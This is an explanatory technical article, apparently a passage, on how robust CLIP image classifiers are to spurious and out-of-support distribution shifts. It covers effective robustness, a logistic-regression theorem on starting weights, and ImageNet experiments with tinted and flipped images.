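# Robustness of CLIP models to spurious tints and out-of-support transformations: what pre-training does and does not buy

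## CLIP, distribution shifts and how robustness is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of image-recognition models that OpenAI released in 2021. The models learned from images and captions from the web, whereas earlier image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted into categories. CLIP soon became known for its robustness, meaning that it loses less accuracy than those earlier classifiers when test images differ from training images, for instance when sketches replace photographs. Many developers now train a CLIP model further on their own smaller dataset and expect the robustness to carry over. It does for some kinds of difference between training and test images, but hardly does for others.

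### Training and uses

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the first CLIP models on 400 million image-text pairs. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length, called representations. The model compares an image with a text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their representations treated as vectors. In each training step the model receives N pairs and computes the similarity of all N × N combinations of image and text. The loss falls as the N true pairs become more similar and the N² − N mismatched ones less similar. This trains the model to pick the right caption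 for each image from N options, and the right image for each caption. N was 32,768, so a vague match was rarely enough to identify the right option.

The simplest way to use CLIP is zero-shot classification, which needs no further training. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model assigns an image to the class whose description has the most similar representation. The best of the original models reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object classes, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Every other use involves training on labelled data for the task. These methods differ in which weights they change and in the starting weights of the final layer (the one that turns a representation into class scores).

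| Use | What the task's data change | Where the final layer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | Nothing | Text representations of the classes |
| Linear probing | The final layer only | Arbitrary values |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | Arbitrary values |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning (LP-FT) | The final layer, then all weights | For the second stage, the result of the linear probe |
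| Fine-tuning from zero-shot weights | All weights | Text representations of the classes |

The methods in the last two rows are meant to limit the damage that full fine-tuning can do to pre-trained features. When the final layer starts from arbitrary values, the first updates change the encoder to fit a layer that cannot yet classify images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposed LP-FT as a remedy. Across ten test sets that differed from the training data, average accuracy was 59.3% for full fine-tuning, 66.2% for linear probing and 68.9% for LP-FT. Starting the final layer from the text representations should give similar protection.

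CLIP's robustness depends on how it is used, so a robustness figure for zero-shot CLIP is a poor guide to a CLIP model adapted to a task. Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on seven alternative test sets for ImageNet and found that it shrank the usual gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%. When they fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's representations of the ImageNet training images, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven other sets fell slightly.

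### Inputs that are new and inputs that are only rarer

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model for its task (the reference distribution) and the data on which it is tested or used (the shifted distribution). In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) sort shifts by whether the shifted distribution contains anything new, using a cat-versus-dog classifier as an example.

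Suppose that 90% of the cats in the training photos are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The setting is then a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. A rule that answered "cat" for every indoor photo and "dog" for every outdoor one would be right 90% of the time. If the test photos reverse the correlation, the same rule is right 10% of the time. The test photos are still of familiar kinds, because the training data included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. This is an in-support shift, where every test input could reasonably have come from the reference distribution and only frequencies or correlations change. Spurious features also occur in medical applications. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that learned to rely on chest tubes, which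 doctors insert after diagnosis.

Suppose instead that all the training photos were taken during the day and the test photos at night. A model may fail because its features depend on daylight, even if the training data contained no misleading correlation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this an out-of-support shift, meaning that some test inputs could not reasonably have come from the reference distribution, so the model has to extrapolate.

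The word "reasonably" loosens the mathematical definition of support, which is roughly the set of inputs to which a distribution gives any probability at all. The strict definition is of little use for photographs, because camera noise alone gives almost any pattern of pixels some minute probability. Under the looser one, an input is in-support if it is likely enough to turn up in a realistic sample, so the boundary is a matter of degree. If only one training cat in 100,000 were outdoors, an outdoor cat would technically be in-support but almost new to the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this consequence and expect pre-training to help a little on in-support shifts that are nearly out-of-support.

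Older categories of shift can include both in-support and out-of-support cases. Under covariate shift, the inputs x change in frequency while p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. Both cat-and-dog examples fit this definition, since a photo of a cat shows a cat whatever the setting or the hour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count covariate shift as typically in-support, but the formal definition also allows new kinds of input. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency while p(x | y), the distribution of images within each class, stays fixed. The shift is therefore in-support unless a class was missing from the reference data. Subpopulation shift, in which subgroups change in proportion, is likewise in-support if the reference data included every subgroup. Some authors also use the term when a subgroup was absent from training, which makes the shift out-of-support.

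*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) draws the most similar distinction, between "correlation shift" and "diversity shift". These correspond closely to in-support and out-of-support shifts, but Ye and colleagues also estimate how much of each a dataset contains. Most of the benchmarks they examined had a lot of one and little of the other. Most algorithms for improving generalization also did better on one group of benchmarks than on the other, which is a reason to distrust any single score for "robustness to distribution shift".

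### Two datasets, two sources of bias

Both definitions of support refer to the task data. A fine-tuned CLIP model has also learned from the web data used in its pre-training, which causes two confusions.

Pre-training may protect a model against biases in the fine-tuning data, such as the indoor cats, and it may also introduce biases of its own. These are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Salman and others in which a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, remained highly sensitive to tennis balls. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, and a network trained only on CIFAR-10 had no such sensitivity, so the weakness came from pre-training. A zero-shot model never sees a task's training set, so it cannot learn correlations peculiar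 to that set, but Radford and colleagues caution that it can exploit any that the web data and the test data share.

Images missing from a fine-tuning set, such as night photos, may still be plentiful on the web, so they aren't necessarily new to CLIP. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) points out that it is unclear what "in-distribution" means for a model with such broad pre-training. "Reference distribution" is a safer term for the task's data because it doesn't imply anything about what the model has seen before.

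*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses five benchmarks in which a model trains on some visual styles or places and is tested on others. Each test image was scored by its similarity to a text naming its correct class, using CLIP as it was before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy was close to perfect on high-scoring images and could be almost zero on low-scoring ones. All the fine-tuning methods evaluated, including recent ones, struggled on the low-scoring images. The score predicted success much better than whether a large web dataset contained a similar-looking picture. So when a fine-tuned CLIP model handles a style missing from its fine-tuning data, it has often learned that style in pre-training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) goes further and calls the apparent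 generalization of web-trained models an illusion. The benefit is still real for a developer whose cameras also run at night, but it should not extend to inputs that the model did not learn to handle from the web data.

### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

A model's accuracy on shifted data reflects both its robustness and its general competence, so it cannot measure robustness by itself. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, on pairs of reference and shifted test sets. When they plotted shifted accuracy against reference accuracy on a suitable scale, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. The share of variance that the line explained (R²) was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation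 of its test set, and 0.984 for satellite images from different years. Changing the architecture, training for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved models along the line and rarely off it.

The suitable scale for accuracies is the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.674 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. Without a transform like this, a straight line through accuracies would eventually pass 100%.

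Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and others introduced in 2020, is the height of a model above this line. In the version that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, one first trains a set of baseline models from scratch on the reference data and fits a slope a and an intercept b to their probit-scaled accuracies. For a model M with accuracy r(M) on the reference distribution and s(M) on the shifted distribution, effective robustness is then

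ER(M) = s(M) − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(r(M)) + b).

For example, a baseline fit might have slope 0.9 and intercept −0.5, and a pre-trained model might have a reference accuracy of 75%. The probit of 0.75 is 0.674, so the predicted probit under the shift is 0.9 × 0.674 − 0.5 = 0.107, and Φ(0.107) is 54.3%. A model trained from scratch to the same reference accuracy should therefore classify about 54.3% of the shifted images correctly. If the pre-trained model classifies 60% correctly, its effective robustness is about 5.7 percentage points.

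A second model reaches 90% on the reference data and lies exactly on the line. The same calculation gives it 74.3% on the shifted data, 14 points more than the first model, and an effective robustness of zero. The second model looks far more robust by raw shifted accuracy, but its whole advantage comes from being better at the task. Fang and colleagues (2022) likewise note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that ImageNet models score higher under shift simply because they score higher on ImageNet.

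A toy model by Miller and colleagues helps to explain why there should be a line at all, and how pre-training could lift a model off it. Let the two classes be round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the centre by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centre by an amount β in a direction Δ. For a linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1, the reference accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), and substituting the shifted values gives

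Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ.

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. If Δ is a random direction and θ comes from the reference data alone, θ and Δ are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, and the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. All such classifiers sit close to the line. Pre-training data may carry information about Δ, so θ·Δ can be positive and the classifier can rise above the line. The second term can also be negative. When a spurious correlation reverses, the shift points directly against a feature that was predictive in the training data. Each classifier then falls in proportion to its reliance on that feature, so the classifiers need not share a common line.

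### When the measure fails

Effective robustness is informative only if the baseline models follow a strong trend, and on some shifts they don't. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from another hospital. Among models with 95% reference accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. For wildlife photos from new camera locations, the trend among models trained from scratch had an R² of 0.536. A pre-trained model five points above such a trend might be no more robust than a baseline that scored above it by luck.

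Work from 2024 and 2025 links the breakdown to spurious features. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Roughly, the correlation between the spurious features and the label has to reverse or become weak enough in the test data, as Salaudeen and others explain in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed accuracy on the line. A good score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model ignores spurious features, because a model can rely on them and still score well.

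*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can become negatively correlated when noisy training data is combined with irrelevant input features. Spurious features can have the same effect. One could still fit a line to such models, but it would predict higher out-of-distribution accuracy for a model simply because its in-distribution accuracy was lower.

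An overall upward trend may also hide reversals within parts of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets on which higher reference accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy. Such a search will find some subsets in most large datasets, so their existence is weak evidence. But some held more than half of the test set, and the images in the subsets shared recognisable themes, which is stronger evidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) independently supports this finding, since algorithms that try to predict a model's shifted accuracy failed on subgroups with a strong spurious correlation but worked tolerably on subgroups without one.

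Cohen-Wang and colleagues study only shifts for which the baseline models' accuracies before and after the shift have a strong linear relationship. In one of these shifts, a colour tint is correlated with the class in the training images but not in the test images. This restriction keeps effective robustness a valid measure, but it excludes shifts where a spurious feature does so much harm that the linear relationship breaks down. The effective robustness of pre-trained models, such as fine-tuned CLIP models, is unknown on those shifts.

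Even where the line is strong, effective robustness needs careful interpretation for three more reasons. First, it depends on which data count as the reference. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports an analysis in which CLIP models were not significantly more robust than the others once accuracy on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned web photos, was considered alongside accuracy on ImageNet. Second, its importance depends on the size of the shift. Four points of effective robustness are a lot when the shift lowers accuracy by five points, but little when it lowers accuracy by 25. Third, it depends on when training stops. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured pre-trained models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined, even while accuracy on both distributions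 was still improving. A partly fine-tuned model can therefore look more robust than the finished one while classifying fewer shifted images correctly. By the end of fine-tuning, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

### Worst-group accuracy

Some datasets have no separate shifted test set, but contain groups that are rare in the training data. The standard example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to train hair-colour classifiers. In CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so gender is a spurious feature for hair colour. The label and the spurious feature together define four groups: blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

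Average accuracy would barely reflect the problem. In a test set with equal numbers of men and women, blond men would make up 1% of the faces, so a classifier that misclassified all of them would lose only one percentage point. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also describes high averages alongside unacceptable results for particular subgroups in image, text and medical data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues substitute worst-group accuracy for shifted accuracy in the formula for effective robustness to compare pre-trained models with models trained from scratch on CelebA. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to name the spurious feature and label the groups beforehand. A classifier that relied on an unlabelled property, such as the lighting of the portrait, could score well on all four groups and still fail when that property changed.

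## A theorem on when starting weights matter

Fine-tuning a pre-trained model and training from scratch begin with different weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore asked when the starting weights affect the finished model, and proved an answer for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Their Theorem 4.1 is the theoretical basis for expecting pre-training to help only under out-of-support shifts. CLIP is far more complicated than logistic regression, so the theorem gives a reason for this expectation but does not prove it for CLIP.

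### Logistic regression in a subspace

Let an input x be a list of d numbers (its features) and let its label y be +1 or −1. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get a score, w·x. The model answers "positive" if the score is above zero, and 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) is its estimate of the probability that the label is positive. Training lowers the logistic loss,

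L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y w·x)),

where the sum runs over the training examples. Gradient descent starts at some weights w_init and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The training inputs lie in a subspace W_ref with k dimensions, where k is smaller than d. In the proof, W_ref is the span of the training inputs, meaning everything one can build by scaling them and adding them together. Some kind of variation is therefore missing from the data, as when no training photo has a tint.
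2. Some finite weights minimise the loss. This rules out data that a linear rule can classify perfectly, because multiplying the weights of such a rule by a larger number would always lower the loss further.

With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then converges to

ŵ = w*_ref + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W_ref).

The first term lies in W_ref and depends only on the training data. A new input can be split into a part x_in inside W_ref and a part x_out orthogonal to it, which gives a score of w*_ref · x_in + w_init · x_out. If x_out is zero, the score does not depend on the starting weights.

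The proof uses the gradient, which is −Σ y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)). This is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number, so it lies in W_ref and no step can change the part of the weights orthogonal to W_ref. That part also doesn't affect the steps, because it contributes nothing to the score of any training input.

It remains to show that the part inside W_ref always ends in the same place. The curvature of the loss in a direction a is Σ (a·x)² p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability for each example. If a is a non-zero direction in W_ref, then a·x is non-zero for at least one training input, since the training inputs span W_ref. The curvature is therefore positive in every direction inside W_ref. The loss is strictly convex there and has a single minimum, w*_ref, which gradient descent reaches from any start. (The published proof leaves the minus sign out of the gradient and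 then adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, so the two slips cancel.)

### An unseen tint

Suppose each input has two features, shape and tint. In the training data, shape is always 1 and tint is always 0. Three of the four examples are positive and one is negative. Because tint is always 0, its weight has no gradient and keeps its starting value. The shape weight settles at ln 3, or about 1.10, where the predicted probability matches the three-in-four frequency of positive labels.

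A positive test image with a tint, (1, −1), has a score of ln 3 minus the tint weight. A model that started with a tint weight of 0.1 gives it a score of 1.00 and classifies it correctly, while a model that started with a tint weight of 2 gives it −0.90 and gets it wrong. The two models give identical scores on untinted images, so no amount of further untinted data would tell them apart.

Pre-training could supply either starting weight. The tint weight would probably end up near zero if tints were unrelated to the label in the pre-training data, but it could easily be 2 if they were related. A model with no pre-training that started from zero would do slightly better on this image than the one that started at 0.1. The theorem therefore shows that pre-training can matter outside the span, but whether it helps depends on what the model learned from the pre-training data.

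### A spurious tint

In the second example, shape and tint each take the value +1 or −1. Shape agrees with the label 80% of the time and tint 90% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. All four combinations of shape and tint occur, so the training inputs span the whole plane. Strictly, the theorem's first assumption excludes this case because k equals d, but the proof still works. No direction is orthogonal to all the training inputs, so training preserves no part of the starting weights.

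Whatever its starting value, each weight converges to the logarithm of the odds that its feature is right. The limit is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 for shape and ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 for tint. Since ln 9 is larger, the model predicts according to tint whenever the two features disagree. The table shows what happens when tint becomes random in the test data.

| Shape agrees with label | Tint agrees with label | Share of reference data | Share when tint is random | Model's answer |
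|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 72% | 40% | Right |
| Yes | No | 8% | 40% | Wrong |
| No | Yes | 18% | 10% | Right |
| No | No | 2% | 10% | Wrong |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, which is chance. A model that used shape alone would score 80% on both distributions. Following tint is the best possible rule for the reference data, so the drop is not a failure of optimisation. Better starting weights cannot help, because the model lowers its loss by moving away from them.

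### Stopping before the minimum

The theorem describes where gradient descent ends up, but real fine-tuning stops after a fixed number of steps. Suppose pre-training gives an ideal start for the second example, with a shape weight of ln 4 and a tint weight of zero. With gradient descent steps of size 1 on the average loss, the tint weight rises to 0.26 after the first step and overtakes the shape weight on the eighth. The model scores 80% on both distributions through the seventh step, then 90% on the reference data and 50% when tint is random. If both weights start at zero, the model follows tint from the first step.

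So pre-training can give temporary robustness even to an in-support shift. But developers would rarely keep it, because they usually choose the stopping point by accuracy on reference data, which in this example leads them to stop at step eight or later. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, low learning rates or few passes through the data similarly preserved robustness to a spurious tint but generally gave lower accuracy.

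### Data with no finite minimum

Large networks can often classify all their training examples correctly, which breaks the second assumption. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to a linear classifier in that case. From any start, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Because the weights grow without limit, any effect of the starting weights becomes small in comparison.

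The unseen tint can illustrate this if all four training labels are positive. The tint weight still never moves, but the shape weight now grows roughly as log t. If the tint weight starts at 2 and the shape weight at zero, the model misclassifies the tinted test image for about eight steps of size 1 on the average loss, until the shape weight passes 2. If the tint weight starts at 10, correcting the error takes about 22,000 steps. Very long training can therefore override a good or bad start on inputs partly within the span. For an input wholly outside it, such as (0, −1), the starting weights determine the prediction however long training runs.

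Inside the span, the influence of the starting weights fades slowly instead of vanishing at a minimum. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost every dataset, the direction of the weights approaches its limit at a rate of 1/log t, so squaring the number of steps roughly halves the remaining distance. Two models with different starting weights can therefore still differ on familiar inputs after any realistic amount of fine-tuning.

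Many datasets fall between the two cases. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) proves that any dataset splits into a part that a linear rule can separate and a remainder with a unique finite optimum. Suppose a watermark appears on a few positive images in the spurious-tint example and on no negative ones. The watermark's weight grows like log t as long as training continues, while the weights for shape and tint converge to finite values that the other images determine.

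The choice of optimiser also matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step separately and shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If all training inputs are multiples of (1, 2), plain gradient descent moves the weights only along that line. AdamW's rescaling turns the first step towards (1, 1), so it changes the part of the weights orthogonal to (1, 2), which stays fixed in the theorem. Soudry and colleagues also warn that adaptive optimisers change which solution training tends to reach.

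### Span and support

The theorem is about the span of the training inputs, whereas an in-support shift is defined by which inputs could reasonably turn up in the reference data. An input can lie in the span but be out of support, or the reverse.

The span is often much wider than the support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, each made up of 150,528 numbers. ImageNet has more than eight times that many training images, which almost certainly span the entire space of such images. The starting weights of a linear classifier on raw pixels that met the second assumption would therefore not affect its predictions for any image, including sketches and upside-down photos. Predicting a benefit on upside-down photos requires assuming that the relevant subspace lies in some space of learned features, and the theorem gives no way to identify that space.

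The span of a small training set can also be narrower than the support. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, new inputs from the same distribution will usually have a part outside the span. Pre-training can then improve accuracy even without distribution shift. Effective robustness does not count this benefit because it compares models at equal reference accuracy.

Starting weights also matter when two features are perfectly correlated. If shape and tint agree in every training image, the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) span only a diagonal line, and the starting weights determine how much the model relies on each feature. Once some images break the correlation, the inputs span the whole plane, and the starting weights have no effect on the final weights as long as the loss has a minimum. But only those images produce a gradient that changes the difference between the two weights, so if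 they are rare, training takes a long time to remove the effect of the starting weights.

This may explain an exception in the ImageNet experiments, where pre-training gave some robustness to a spurious tint when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest a different but compatible explanation, that pre-trained models extrapolate better from the few counterexamples, and they point to a similar finding by Tu and others for language models.

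### Networks that learn features

In logistic regression the features are fixed, whereas full fine-tuning of CLIP changes them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* analyses the simplest model in which this happens, a two-layer linear network. The first layer B turns an input x into features Bx, and the second layer v turns these into a prediction, v·Bx. As in Theorem 4.1, fine-tuning leaves the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data unchanged. But the second layer, which applies to all inputs, changes to suit the altered features of the training data.

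A small example with a single feature shows the effect. The correct output is the sum of two inputs, and pre-training has found the right feature, B = (1, 1). The second layer, a single weight v, starts at zero, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with the target 1. Gradient descent on the squared error, with very small steps, raises v from 0 to 0.79 and the first entry of B from 1 to 1.27, where their product is 1 and the error is zero. The second entry of B is still 1, so the prediction for the unseen input (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1. If training had changed only v, it would have reached v = 1, and both predictions would have been correct.

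In this model, fine-tuning preserves the pre-trained features outside the span but can still change the predictions there. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the second layer starts from random values or zero and the pre-trained features are good, the error outside the span stays above a positive bound throughout training, so early stopping cannot remove it. LP-FT prevents this error if the features are perfect. In their experiments, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on shifted test data even when they used that data to choose the stopping point, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

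Their measurements also show that the linear theory describes a deep network only loosely. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise animal categories and tested it on species missing from the training images. The features of the familiar species moved by 0.0188 on average, and those of the unfamiliar species moved by 0.0167, or 89% as much. In the linear theory, features orthogonal to the training data would not move at all. Some movement was to be expected because the new species surely share many features with the old ones, but fine-tuning left very little about these images unaffected.

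The neural tangent kernel restores linearity by approximating a network as a linear function of small changes to its weights. The number of dimensions d is then the number of weights, which usually far exceeds the number of training examples. This makes the theorem's first assumption easy to meet but usually breaks the second, because with so many dimensions some setting of the weights will fit every label. The approximation also assumes that fine-tuning barely changes the features.

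### Later theory of initialisation

Two papers from 2026 study fine-tuning in diagonal linear networks, where each feature's effective weight is a product of weights from two layers. The loss is no longer convex in the underlying weights, but the networks are still simple enough to analyze mathematically. In both papers, pre-training changes which solution gradient descent reaches among the many that fit the training data.

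Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, found that this influence depends on the scale of the initial weights. In one limit, fine-tuning minimises the sum of β²/|β_PT| over the features, where β is a feature's new effective weight and β_PT is its weight after pre-training. This penalises a feature less if it was strong in pre-training. Suppose that shape and tint are identical throughout the fine-tuning data, that their weights must add up to 1, and that pre-training left shape with a weight of 4 and tint with a weight of 1. Fine-tuning then gives shape a weight of 0.8 and tint 0.2. In another limit, which very large initial weights produce, the penalty does not depend on pre-training and each feature gets 0.5. So even where the fine-tuning data do not determine how much the model relies on each feature, pre-training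 may not affect the result.

Anguita and colleagues tested the effect of the scale of the initial weights by pre-training a ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small images, and fine-tuning it on the other two. Larger initial weights led to worse generalisation after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. These tests involved no spurious feature. The theory also assumes that the model's predictions are reset to zero before fine-tuning, so it applies poorly to a CLIP model that starts as a zero-shot classifier.

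*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) keeps the pre-trained predictions as the starting point and assumes that only s of d features are relevant to the new task. In the limit it studies, fine-tuning tends to preserve which features the pre-trained model used and the signs of their weights, but not the sizes. A feature already in use adds no penalty if its weight keeps the same sign, whereas a new feature adds a penalty equal to the absolute value of its weight.

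This can greatly reduce the data that fine-tuning requires. Without noise, the sufficient number of examples grows in proportion to s + f + m log d, plus a term for the desired confidence, where m is the number of relevant features that pre-training missed or gave the wrong sign, and f is the number of irrelevant features that it included. With d = 10,000 features, of which s = 20 are relevant, this comes to 204 if pre-training found none of the relevant features and 66 if it found 15 and included no irrelevant ones, ignoring the constant of proportionality.

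The irrelevant features in f resemble spurious features inherited from pre-training, and they can persist for the same reason. Fine-tuning does not penalize keeping them, so it has no built-in tendency to drop them. Enough noiseless data still removes them. With noisy data, Declèves and colleagues have to stop training early to avoid fitting the noise, and they guarantee only that fine-tuning adds no new irrelevant features. The inherited ones may remain, and in general a larger dataset does not change that guarantee.

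The sensitivity to tennis balls was an inherited bias of this kind in a real network. In the same paper, *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman and others also planted artificial biases in the pre-training data. A few altered images could be enough for a bias to survive fine-tuning, and in some settings a bias survived even when the researchers had removed it from the fine-tuning data.

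## Controlled experiments with tinted and flipped images

Theorem 4.1 covers only linear classifiers, and deep networks follow the linear theory only loosely, so experiments are needed to test whether a fine-tuned CLIP model behaves as the theorem suggests. Natural test sets are poorly suited to this because they usually mix familiar kinds of image with new ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead created four shifts by altering ImageNet, so they could control exactly what the training images contained. Two of the shifts are in-support and two are out-of-support.

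### The four shifts

| Shift | Reference images | Shifted images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 classes supply 20% of the images, the other 500 supply 80% | The two shares change places | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
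| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

Tinting mixes 75% of each pixel's original colour with 25% of a fixed colour. For example, a grass pixel might have red, green and blue values of (80, 140, 60) on a scale from 0 to 255. A pure red tint, (255, 0, 0), raises its red value to 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 255 = 123.75 and lowers green to 105 and blue to 45, so the grass turns brown. A pure blue tint would give (60, 105, 108.75), a dull teal.

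The tint preserves almost all the information in a photo. Whatever its colour, it shrinks the difference between any two pixels to 75% of the original, so edges and shapes remain. Someone who knew the tint could undo it by subtracting its contribution and dividing by 0.75. For example, a tinted value of 123.75 becomes (123.75 − 63.75)/0.75 = 80. If a model loses accuracy on tinted photos, the cause is therefore what it has learned about colour.

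In the spurious tint shift, the tint is also a very good clue. Suppose each of the 1,000 classes has its own colour and the random tints come from the same 1,000 colours. A photo of a goldfish then has the goldfish colour with probability 0.5 + 0.5/1000, and a photo of a tractor has it with probability 0.5/1000. The goldfish colour therefore multiplies the odds of "goldfish" against "tractor" by 1,001. A model that could read tints perfectly should predict "goldfish" unless the rest of the photo favoured "tractor" by more than 1,001 to 1. Real networks can't read tints perfectly, because scenes such as snow and forest differ in colour even before tinting, but training still strongly rewards using them.

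Label shift harms accuracy even when no feature is misleading. Suppose an image is three times as likely to occur in a rare class as in a common one. In the reference data, the common class is four times as frequent, so the odds are 4 to 3 in its favour. If the two classes swap frequencies, the odds become 12 to 1 in favour of the originally rare class. The best answer for the same image has changed, and better visual features would not give a model the new class frequencies.

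The flip turns each image top to bottom. During training, all the models saw images that were mirrored left to right at random, so an upside-down flip is about as strange to them as a rotation by 180 degrees. (Two passages in the appendix describe this shift as padding, which means adding a black border. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used padding in a separate test on CIFAR-10, and both the main text and the detailed specification describe flips.)

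### Models and baseline

The baseline was a ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that cuts each image into squares of 32 × 32 pixels and processes them together. For each shift, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained this network from scratch on the reference images for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They measured its accuracy on both distributions at epochs 50 to 85 and fitted the line for effective robustness to these results. Such a line is normally fitted to many different models, but that would have taken too much computing. Miller and colleagues had found that the two accuracies often have a strong linear relationship across the stages of a single training run, and that other models follow the same relationship.

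Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP and AugReg, two pre-trained networks with the same architecture, on the same reference images. AugReg had learned from labelled images instead of captions. The researchers used full fine-tuning and LP-FT on both networks, and also fine-tuned CLIP from zero-shot weights, which makes five combinations of model and method. Fine-tuning lasted eight epochs. They tried six values between 0.000001 and 0.0003 for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and kept the one with the highest reference accuracy, as developers usually would. The error bars come from four random trials.

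### The same tints with different training data

The pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on the unseen tint shift and the flip shift, but close to none on the spurious tint shift and the label shift. The theorem suggests this pattern, although it doesn't cover the networks tested here.

The two tint shifts are the most informative comparison because both use ImageNet photos with random tints as test images. The pre-trained models could cope with such photos, since they outperformed the baseline on them after fine-tuning on untinted photos. Their advantage disappeared when the fine-tuning photos were also tinted and half of those tints indicated the class.

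In that setting, the training data included tinted photos, so the models trained from scratch learned to handle them and lost their main disadvantage. The tints also helped predict the label, so every model could benefit from relying on them. Pre-training could still have helped by making CLIP less likely to rely on the tints, but it didn't.

A little arithmetic shows what such an advantage would have required. The shifted images are just like the randomly tinted half of the reference images, so a model should have the same accuracy s on both. If its accuracy on the class-tinted half is u, then its reference accuracy is

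r = 0.5u + 0.5s.

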